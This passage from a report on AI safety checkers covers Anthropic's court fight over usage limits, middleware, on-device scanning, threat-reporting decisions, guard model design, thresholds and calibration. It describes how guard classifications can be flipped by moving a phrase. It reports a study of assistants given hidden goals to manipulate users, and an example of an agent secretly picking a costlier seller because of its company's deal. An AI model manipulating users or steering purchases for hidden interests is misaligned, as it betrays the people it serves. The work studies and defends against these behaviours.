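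Michael later explained what he meant by this. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. By his account, then, Anthropic would decide each request itself. A company that writes a rule may see this as flexibility, since the alternative is a rule without exceptions, but a commander in the middle of an operation would reasonably see it as a private company deciding whether the operation goes ahead. Any developer that controls a checker for a customer with urgent work faces the same difficulty, and it is better to settle who can grant an exception, and how fast, before anyone needs one.

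### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it, and could not see the Department's prompts. A deployed model does not change on its own. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before use. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. She also found that Anthropic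 did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends on a definition that includes the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant it. The majority's concern was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a line quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

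The majority reached this result without relying on a secret off-switch. At the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, because the government would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. In his opinion for the D.C. Circuit, he relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Lin's court weighed that dispute differently. Lin noted that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation, and that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object.

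The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, yet the Department included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The Department acted only when talks over the contract term broke down. On whether the decision was wise, the majority held that weighing the risks was up to the President and the Secretary of War (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

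Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at deception and sabotage and that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern.

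Her warning matters to anyone who sells the US government a model with a checker attached. A classifier that refuses a request under the vendor's policy also "denies" the use of a product, in the majority's sense of the word. OpenAI claims more technical control over its deployment than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI is protected because the Department has agreed to its terms, but on this reading of the law that protection could end if the Department changed its mind. The law covers only federal purchases of information technology, so the ruling does not affect a bank or a hospital that buys an assistant.

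The appeals ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision stands until the full court acts. Lin's ruling on the other designation was still in force when the appeals court decided.

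### Middleware

People who distrust both large companies and governments may prefer to choose a checker from someone else. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, and colleagues proposed this for social media in a 2020 report. They called it middleware, meaning software from independent companies that sits between a large platform and its users and filters what each user sees. One user might choose a newspaper's filter and another a religious group's. The filter could take over the ranking of posts completely or only add labels, for example to mark a disputed claim.

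Fukuyama and colleagues were mainly worried about political power. A platform that decides what hundreds of millions of people read could swing an election, and they doubted that breaking up the companies would solve this. They also didn't want the government to decide what people may read. Middleware would leave the platforms large but spread the power to filter among many competitors.

Daphne Keller, a lawyer and platform regulation scholar who is sympathetic to the idea, set out its practical problems in a 2021 article, *The Future of Platform Power*. Privacy is a difficult one, because a social media feed consists largely of other people's posts. A user can agree to share their own data with a filtering company, but can't agree on behalf of a friend who meant a post for a small circle. An app had already caused a scandal at Facebook by passing data about its users' friends to the consultancy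 Cambridge Analytica. But if middleware companies can see only public posts, they cannot filter much of what users read.

She objects that moderation is costly because it takes people who know many languages and local contexts. If ten companies filter the same platform, each may have to interpret the same post separately. The revenue problem is that platforms depend on advertising revenue and have little reason to share it with a company that rearranges their feed. Without a share, the filtering companies would have to charge users, who are used to paying nothing.

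Keller's privacy objection is weaker for an ordinary conversation with an assistant, since most of the text comes from the user and the assistant. It applies fully when the assistant reads email or shared documents. A user who lets an outside checker monitor an assistant's work in their inbox also gives it access to emails from people who have never heard of the checker. An operator can limit this exposure by running the checker on the user's device or by showing it only the proposed action, though the checker then has less information.

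The cost problem is different for assistants. On a platform, one verdict on a popular post can serve a million readers, and competing filters lose part of that saving. Conversations with assistants are mostly unique, so there are few verdicts to share. Each extra checker adds a model call per exchange, but language models now do much of the reading that Keller expected people to do.

Checkers may also be easier to fund, because many users and businesses already pay for assistants and the price can include a checker. But a developer that earns money from advertising or purchases has the same reason as a social media platform to block outside filters. In either case, someone using the developer's own app generally can't add another company's filter, though a business that builds on a rented model can put any checker it likes in front of the model.

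Middleware also works best for content that is legal but unwanted. Fukuyama and colleagues did not intend users to choose a filter that lets illegal material through. For assistants, this suggests two checkers with different operators. The developer or deployer would run one that checks only for harm to others and that the user cannot switch off. The user would choose the other to protect their own interests.

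### Checkers on the user's own device

Running a checker on the user's phone can keep private text away from a server, but it doesn't put the user in charge of the checker. The clearest example is a disputed plan Apple announced in August 2021 for iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, compare it with a list of fingerprints from child protection organisations, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. After about 30 matches, Apple would be able to decrypt the results for the matching photos, and an employee would review them and report the account.

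Apple argued that this was more private than searching everyone's photos on its servers, because it would learn nothing about photos that didn't match. Fourteen security researchers, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, replied in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that a search on a server reaches only what people choose to upload, while a program on the phone can reach everything stored there. The limit to photos being uploaded to iCloud was Apple's policy decision, and a later update or a government order could remove it.

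They also pointed out that users could not see what the phone was searching for, because the list consisted of fingerprints and nobody could tell from reading it whether someone had added a political poster. Apple planned to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. This makes such an addition harder, but it depends on neither government pressuring both organisations. Criminals could study the program on their own phones and learn to evade it, and everyone else would risk false matches. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022.

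The answers to the five questions in the table show that this checker served Apple and the child protection organisations more than the user. They decided what it looked for, and Apple would have received the results and heard any appeal. The user's phone would have supplied the computing power, and the user would have faced the consequences of a false match. The user could have avoided the check only by giving up iCloud Photos.

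A phone assistant's checker can work the same way, for instance by reporting suspicious requests to the developer. Such a checker enforces someone else's rules against the user, and its operator should say so, even if some of the reports could prevent serious crimes. If the supplier advertises it as the user's protection, the user should at least be able to read its policy, see its verdicts and stop it from sending them elsewhere.

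### Who decides after a flag

When a checker flags a user who may be dangerous, someone has to decide whether to ban the user or alert the police, as well as whether to show the reply. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that employees had reviewed the account and some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it judged that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

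On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI then contacted the police. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its rule for reporting users, and that it would have reported the first account under the new rule.

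The checker and the referral to human reviewers had both worked. A better classifier would not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI's own staff made the decision that mattered afterwards, under a rule the company had written. The ban may have made things worse in one respect, since it ended OpenAI's view of that account without stopping the user.

Companies shouldn't necessarily report every such flag. Suppose reviewers confirm 5,000 accounts a year with violent fantasies, and five of their owners will go on to attack someone. Reporting all of them gives the police 999 false leads for each real one. Some of those reported will be novelists, and others will be people in distress who stop talking to anyone once they learn that the police may read what they say. Reporting only users who mention a target or a date avoids this but misses attackers who never mention either. Knowing how one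 case ended makes the right decision look more obvious than it was in June 2025.

The police are better placed to judge a threat, because they can check for weapons, earlier incidents and other reports about the same person. But they can only check if someone tells them about the threat, and a company that decides not to report it can easily keep that decision secret. Users who lose an account can complain, but nobody appeals on behalf of possible victims who don't know that a flag exists.

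An operator whose checker looks for threats should therefore decide before launch who may contact the police, on what evidence and within how many hours, and whether a banned user can register again. Someone outside the company should also regularly review a sample of the cases the operator decided not to report. Without that review, the operator will learn that its threshold for reporting is too high only from cases like Tumbler Ridge.

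## Choosing a guard model and setting its threshold

Published test results are only a rough guide to choosing a guard model and setting its threshold, because the tests contain a far larger share of harmful items than ordinary traffic does.

### What goes in and what comes out

A guard model receives a policy and a piece of conversation, and returns a label, a score or a written reason. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, returns a score. In an example from Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the model's documentation, the input has three parts. An instruction asks for strict moderation, and a question asks whether the content promotes physical violence. The third part is the text to judge: a user asks how to hurt someone without being caught, and the assistant starts to help. The model must answer "yes" or "no". If z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the two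 words, the software computes

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

and flags the text if s is above 0.5, unless the operator sets another threshold. An operator with ten rules can ask ten separate questions, at the cost of ten calls, or list the rules in the instruction and ask one broad question.

According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the system message, the standing instructions that a language model reads first. The model then replies with its reasoning about the text, followed by a verdict of violation or safe.

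*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardAdvisor, which also gives a label and a short explanation but doesn't block anything. The software puts the label and explanation in front of the user's message, and the assistant reads them before answering. This avoids needless refusals, but it relies on the assistant to act on the advice.

Most guard models estimate how likely a label is, given the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turned this around in a model called LLaDA-Guard. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were harmful and how likely if it were harmless, and scores the difference:

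s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

A positive score triggers a flag. The aim is for the score to reflect the whole text rather than a single phrase. Lek and colleagues show that in several common guard models the words "credit card details" can push the score close to certainty, and that moving the phrase within the sentence can reverse the classification.

### Fixed lists and written policies

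Some guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training, and others read a policy that the operator supplies at run time. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) put Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard in the first group, and gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma, Nemotron 3.5 and their own model in the second. The distinction isn't sharp, because the first Llama Guard took its policy as text, but a model trained mostly on one policy may keep applying that policy after the operator rewrites the text.

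A fixed list of categories is enough for an operator whose rules match it. It fails when the same text is acceptable in one product and harmful in another. For example, an explanation of a software attack might be acceptable in a security research tool but harmful in a children's app. A fixed list also has no category for harmless requests that a particular assistant shouldn't handle.

Uber built its own guard for this last case. A ride-booking assistant should not give medical advice, even though no list of harms includes it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber drafts the policy. A language model reads the assistant's code, tools and instructions, then lists the requests the assistant should accept. The guard then runs in "shadow mode", judging real traffic without blocking any of it, and Uber adds legitimate requests that the list missed. Uber also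 uses a second list, of known attacks and off-topic requests, because a list of permitted requests is never complete and blocks too many customers when used alone.

A general-purpose guard can't enforce a boundary that nobody has described to it. On Uber's test, one such guard caught 57.3% of off-topic requests, while a tailored guard caught 93.5%. The share of items wrongly approved was 25.0% with the general guard and 4.7% with the tailored one. Uber designed the test around the same idea as the tailored guard, so other companies may not see the same gain.

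Long policies are harder to apply than short ones. OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels matched under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025), the technical report on these models, states that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of items fully right, ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%. This measure is strict. With five policies and unrelated errors, a model that is right 86% of the time on each policy would get everything right on only 47% of items. Still, an operator who needs to know which rule a message broke should expect more mistakes than one who needs only a yes or no.

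*Jev-Guard* (2026) tries to shorten the task by arranging the rules in a tree with 73 end points. A small classifier follows the branches to the rule that applies, then judges the action under that rule alone. Operators can edit the tree, but if the classifier chooses the wrong branch near the top, it will apply the wrong rule.

### Small classifiers and reasoning models

A classifier that produces only a label is much faster than a model that writes out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3 at 29 milliseconds per item, Llama Guard 4 at 62, and Roblox Guard at 244. Roblox Guard writes about 54 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, while the other two write three or four.

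Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a larger gap. A 3-billion-parameter guard that reasoned before its verdict took about ten seconds on one graphics card, while Na's own 2-billion-parameter classifier, which generates no text, took 68 milliseconds. Both were trained on the same 123,093 examples. The classifier scored slightly higher than the guard on assistants' replies (77.3 versus 76.6 out of 100). It scored lower on users' requests (75.9 versus 78.7), mostly because of images.

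The reasoning had little influence on the verdicts. When Na made the slower guard reason again about the same text, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases, and longer reasoning was no more accurate than shorter. Operators should therefore be careful about treating the written reasons as the real grounds for a block. *ConsisGuard* (2026) warns that a guard's reasons may contradict its verdict or be only weakly connected to it, and OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy.

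Na tested only one reasoning guard of modest size, and reasoning may help more with unfamiliar policies. Calvi and colleagues tested guard models on categories they had designed separately from Shieldstral's training categories. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. Calvi and colleagues credit gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, its size and the detailed policies it received, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of each.

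OpenAI recommends a reasoning model when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when the operator has too few examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. In its own products, OpenAI runs small classifiers first to choose what the reasoning model should read. Sometimes it lets the reasoning model finish after the user has already seen the reply, which removes the delay but may leave a harmful reply visible for a while.

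### How guard models learn

Developers make most guard models by training a general language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless. The labels come from many datasets that define harm differently. Calvi and colleagues converted these datasets into yes-or-no questions and had a language model remove items whose labels didn't match its own classification. The full training set had about 54.1 million examples. This filtering removes obvious mistakes, but it also makes the guard's classifications more like those of the filtering model.

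About 4.4 million of the examples were synthetic. A language model rewrote harmless sentences so that each broke one rule but not a similar one, for example by describing a beating but not a kidnapping. Each rewritten text appeared twice in training, once with a question about the rule it broke and the answer "yes", and once with a question about the similar rule and the answer "no". A guard that only recognises unpleasant text would answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

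Reasoning guards need a different kind of training. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal model behind gpt-oss-safeguard, with reinforcement learning that rewarded consistent judgements under a given policy and taught the model to explain them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making tightly controlled drugs. Language models turn the rules into large numbers of example conversations, some allowed and some forbidden. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

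The first version, from 2025, was expensive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its extra computing cost at 23.7% and the increase in refusals of harmless requests at 0.38%. The 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give results for the steps in between:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
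|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as in Claude Code's auto mode, so that the expensive classifier runs on only a small share of traffic. In the final design, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refused about one in 110 of those exchanges.

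The first stage in the final design is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the assistant's model computes while it writes. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier, in nearly equal parts. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents its assistant generally can't build one.

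Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design themselves and measured a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the final design's 0.05% is a drop of about a third, rather than the 87% drop from 0.38% that Anthropic reports. Their figures count every refusal, including correct ones, so they aren't false positive rates. The final design was running in shadow mode, so users couldn't complain about wrong refusals.

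### Comparing open models

Published comparisons usually rank guard models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items the model catches). A perfect score is 100. The table gives results on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to an open-source chatbot, from two teams that each included a model of their own. The last column shows how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, such as a question about killing a mosquito, each model let through.

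| Model | Developer | Parameters | ToxicChat F1 (Mistral) | ToxicChat F1 (Lek and colleagues) | Harmless prompts passed (Lek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | 84.1 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 79.8 | – | – |
| LLaDA-Guard | Lek and colleagues | 8 billion | – | 77.6 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | 75.6 | 68.9 | 80.2% |
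| Granite Guardian | IBM | 5 billion | – | 72.8 | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | NVIDIA | 4 billion | 72.2 | – | – |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | 62.4 | 68.3 | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 51.0 | 51.2 | 93.2% |

A lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Each team's own model comes first in that team's F1 column, and the teams' scores for Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma differ by six or seven points on the same test. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and Mistral averaged the results of treating it as harmful and as harmless. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard have the same average across Mistral's text benchmarks, 84.9, so an operator can choose between them based on speed and how unusual the policy is.

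Llama Guard 4 reads images as well as text, but it scored slightly below Llama Guard 3 in text tests by Lek and colleagues and in those of *RealGuard*, and it took twice as long. It has a low F1 on ToxicChat but rarely flags harmless prompts that sound alarming, so an operator who mainly worries about annoying users might still consider it.

Even that advantage depends on the test. Huang and colleagues used a broader collection of harmless prompts, including ordinary questions and messages with deliberate errors. Llama Guard 4 passed only 64% of these prompts, while Granite Guardian passed 92%. Lek and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with Llama Guard 4 at 93% and Granite Guardian at 73%. The two teams may have used different versions of Granite Guardian, but an operator whose customers ask for tax advice can also learn little from prompts about killing mosquitoes. A few thousand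 messages from the operator's own users are a better test than either collection.

### Running a model or buying a service

A hosted classifier saves the operator from buying hardware and hiring people to maintain it, but it requires sending users' messages to another company. If the assistant already runs on someone else's servers, the classifier's host becomes a second outside recipient of those messages. If the operator runs the assistant on its own servers to keep sensitive data such as medical records in-house, a hosted classifier may defeat that purpose.

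The vendor decides when to change the classifier. An update can shift the scores, so a threshold that flagged 0.4% of acceptable messages in March could flag 1% in April. An operator should ask for a version number with every verdict, notice before an update, and a period in which both versions are available for comparison. The vendor can also end the service entirely, as Google's withdrawal of Perspective API shows. A downloaded model does not change until the operator replaces it, but it also won't improve against new attacks until then.

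Hosted services often limit operators to the vendor's policy categories. An open model that accepts any policy lets operators write their own rules and keep them private, but they may have to run the model themselves. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that the company offers no hosted version of Shieldstral. The model fits on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

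Na's timings give a rough estimate of the hardware needed. At 68 milliseconds per exchange, a single card would take about 19 hours to check a million exchanges one after another, so it could just keep up with a million a day if they arrived evenly. At ten seconds per exchange, the same work would occupy about 117 cards running continuously. In both cases, processing several exchanges at once reduces the number of cards needed, while busy hours increase it.

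### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A guard model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the items it labels harmful with 90% confidence should be harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups items by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

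Lek and colleagues measured an average gap of 13.8 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was still the best model in their comparison at ranking items from least to most harmful. A model can rank items correctly and still assign them the wrong probabilities. Na's classifier had a gap of 4.3 points, which fell to 1.5 after a standard correction that rescales all scores by a single number.

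The scores from the reasoning guard that Na tested were not useful, because 99.8% of them were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited the guard to flagging 1% of harmless items, it caught only about a tenth as many harmful ones as before. An operator who uses such a guard gets a fixed balance between flagging harmless items and missing harmful ones.

Good calibration on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case when it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the required confidence so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases. On three unfamiliar tests, a version without their calibration training decided only 34% to 42%. An operator who had hired enough reviewers for a fifth of the cases would have had about three times that many cases to review.

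Even a perfectly calibrated score overstates the probability of harm when harmful items become rarer. Suppose a model was calibrated on a test set that was half harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. In traffic with 999 acceptable exchanges for every harmful one, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability just under 1%. Lek and colleagues' formula for turning a score into a probability explicitly assumes that half the items are harmful. Operators can correct for the difference if they know roughly how common harm is in their traffic, and if the harmful and acceptable items otherwise resemble those in the test.

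### Less common languages and dialects

Guard models tend to do worse outside English. Mistral reports that Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 74.3 on WildGuardTest's English prompts and 62.1 on PolyGuard's prompts, which cover 17 languages. Shieldstral's score falls less, from 88.1 to 84.6. But on RTP-LX's prompts, which cover 28 languages, Shieldstral scores 70.3 and Nemotron 3.5 scores 86.1, so a model that leads in English may not lead in other languages. These tests may differ in more than language, and an average over 28 languages can hide a complete failure in one of them.

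OpenAI reports how accurately gpt-oss-safeguard answers multiple-choice knowledge questions in each of 14 languages. The 20-billion-parameter version gets 81.9% right in Spanish, 63.5% in Swahili and 52.6% in Yoruba. These scores don't measure how often it would misclassify Yoruba text, but a model that understands the language this poorly is unlikely to apply a subtle policy to it correctly.

Dialects are harder to assess. Mistral lists Arabic as one of Shieldstral's twelve languages and warns that reliability varies between languages, but gives no separate results for spoken varieties such as Moroccan or Gulf Arabic. An operator with users in Casablanca should collect a few hundred of their messages, have local speakers label them, and calculate both error rates for that group alone. Slang can cause false alarms as well as misses. Huang and colleagues trained GuardAdvisor on harmless messages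 with typing errors, slang and mixed languages so that it would treat such messages as ordinary writing.

### Familiar test questions

Developers train guard models on public datasets and report scores on tests drawn from the same or similar datasets. A model can do well on these tests by learning how the test-makers write and label examples, even if it has never seen the exact questions.

The clearest figures come from Calvi and colleagues, who trained a version of Shieldstral on public data alone. This version scored 88.5 on Aegis 2.0, a widely used public benchmark, but only 61.1 on their new set of categories, where it caught 46% of violations. Adding the synthetic pairs raised the score on the new categories to 84.4 and slightly lowered the Aegis score, to 87.1. An operator who compared the two versions on Aegis alone would have picked the worse one for a new policy.

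Familiarity does not explain the whole 27-point gap. The new test asks models to separate closely related harms, which is harder than telling harmful text from harmless text. The test also resembles the synthetic training data in form, which favours Shieldstral, although gpt-oss-safeguard still came first on the final version. Operators can protect themselves by keeping some of their own labelled messages private and never using them to choose examples, adjust the policy or set the threshold.

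### A million exchanges a day

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its checker has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode. The checker flags 830 of the harmful exchanges and misses 170. It also flags 3,996 of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so about 17% of its 4,826 flags are correct.

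The same checker would score very well on a benchmark in which half the items were harmful. More than 99% of its flags would be right, and its F1 would be about 90, compared with about 28 on the assistant's real traffic. The difference comes entirely from the smaller share of harmful items in real traffic.

The 0.4% and 17% rates are for auto mode's two stages combined. The first stage alone would flag 934 harmful exchanges and 84,915 acceptable ones a day, so about 1% of its flags would be correct. The second stage removes almost 81,000 of those false alarms but also lets through 104 harmful exchanges that the first had flagged.

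Human reviewers could go through the remaining 4,826 flags. At two minutes each, this would take about 160 hours a day, or 20 full-time people. If they judged 95% of cases correctly, they would confirm 789 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly confirm about 200 of the acceptable ones, so about 80% of the final flags would be right. Missed harmful exchanges would rise from 170 to 211.

To find more of the missed exchanges, the operator has to review some that the checker passed. A random sample is little help, because only one in about 5,900 is harmful, and a reviewer who read 1,000 would probably find none. Reviewing the exchanges on which the checker was least certain works better. When Na's classifier handed off the least certain half of its test cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Half of a million exchanges is far too many for people to review, but a slower model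 could read the most doubtful 5%.

The operator could also move the threshold. The middle row below shows the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same checker.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Acceptable, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.1% | 30% | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
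| As in the example | 0.4% | 17% | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| Lower | 1% | 10% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

At the higher threshold, the largest share of flags is correct, but the guard model also misses the most harm. The best row therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator would accept to prevent one miss.

Moving from the highest threshold to the middle one catches 130 more harmful exchanges and adds 2,997 false alarms, or about 23 per extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the lowest catches another 70 and adds 5,994 false alarms, or about 86 per extra catch. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if missing a harmful exchange is as bad as 23 to 86 false alarms. If a miss is worse than that, the lowest threshold is best, and if it is less bad, the highest is.

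With calibrated scores, the operator can calculate the threshold directly. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the exchange through costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any exchange with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. The common default threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. The 2% has to be the probability of harm in the operator's own traffic, which can differ from the model's score. If the model was calibrated on a test set that was half harmful, a 2% chance in this example corresponds to a score of about 0.95, so an operator who set the threshold to 0.02 would flag a huge number of acceptable exchanges.

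How much harm an error does depends on the type of content and on what happens after the guard model flags it. Missing a plan for a violent attack is far worse than missing an insult, so a single threshold will be wrong for at least one of them. A guard model that answers a separate question for each rule can have a separate threshold for each. A false alarm also does less harm if the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, so the threshold can be lower in that case.

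For the worst harms, nobody can convincingly quantify how bad a miss would be. Operators can instead decide how many false alarms they will accept and set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first two designs in the earlier table then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's live traffic. These rates differ by almost a factor of two despite the same setting on public data, so an operator should measure the refusal rate on its own traffic before turning on blocking.

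*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out what such measurements can guarantee for assistants that take actions. If the traffic stays the same, a set of labelled examples is enough to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the average error rate, although meeting the limit may require blocking everything. The guarantee fails once blocking changes what the assistant does next. A blocked assistant may try another route, and examples gathered without blocking contain no such attempts. The operator can therefore use shadow mode to set a first threshold, but has to measure both error rates again on a small share of traffic with blocking turned on.

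## Building a checker that works for the user

A company sets its checker's threshold by how much errors hurt the company. If the checker works for the user, the threshold depends instead on how much errors hurt the user, and the checker looks for different harms: manipulation, hidden selling, emotional dependence and the loss of private data. An assistant can cause any of these without breaking a content policy. For example, Llama Guard isn't designed to flag an assistant that recommends a hotel because the hotel pays a commission.

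A user-side checker usually advises and leaves the decision to the user, who bears the loss if things go wrong. Advice also makes sense because a single flattering or pushy message seldom proves anything.

Hidden selling is especially hard to see in a conversation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and chooses the more expensive offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A checker that reads only the conversation sees a purchase within budget, so it would have to look up prices itself to catch this. Users can't easily check for hidden selling from what companies tell them. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, note that Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

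### The warden experiment

The best evidence on manipulation comes from the warden study of May 2026. Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online and gave each of them four decisions to talk through with an AI assistant. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the four, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants also had a warden, running on a weaker model than the assistant, that sent them private notes. It was instructed to step in only on clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt or growing pressure. Each note gave a risk level and one concrete thing to do.

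Participants chose the hostile assistant's target option 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Decision | What the hostile assistant wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory to build a simple website | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold plan that could well pay less than the safe one | 38 points |
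| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points (not statistically significant) |

The hiring result may reflect the study's small size. Each decision had only about 30 hostile conversations with a warden and 30 without, so a real effect of 19 points could easily miss significance. Hiring may also be a harder case for a warden. A request for the whole home directory is plainly more than a website needs, and a warden can point this out from one message. An adviser raising doubts about a job candidate may be steering the user or doing what the user asked for.

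### The cost of wrong warnings

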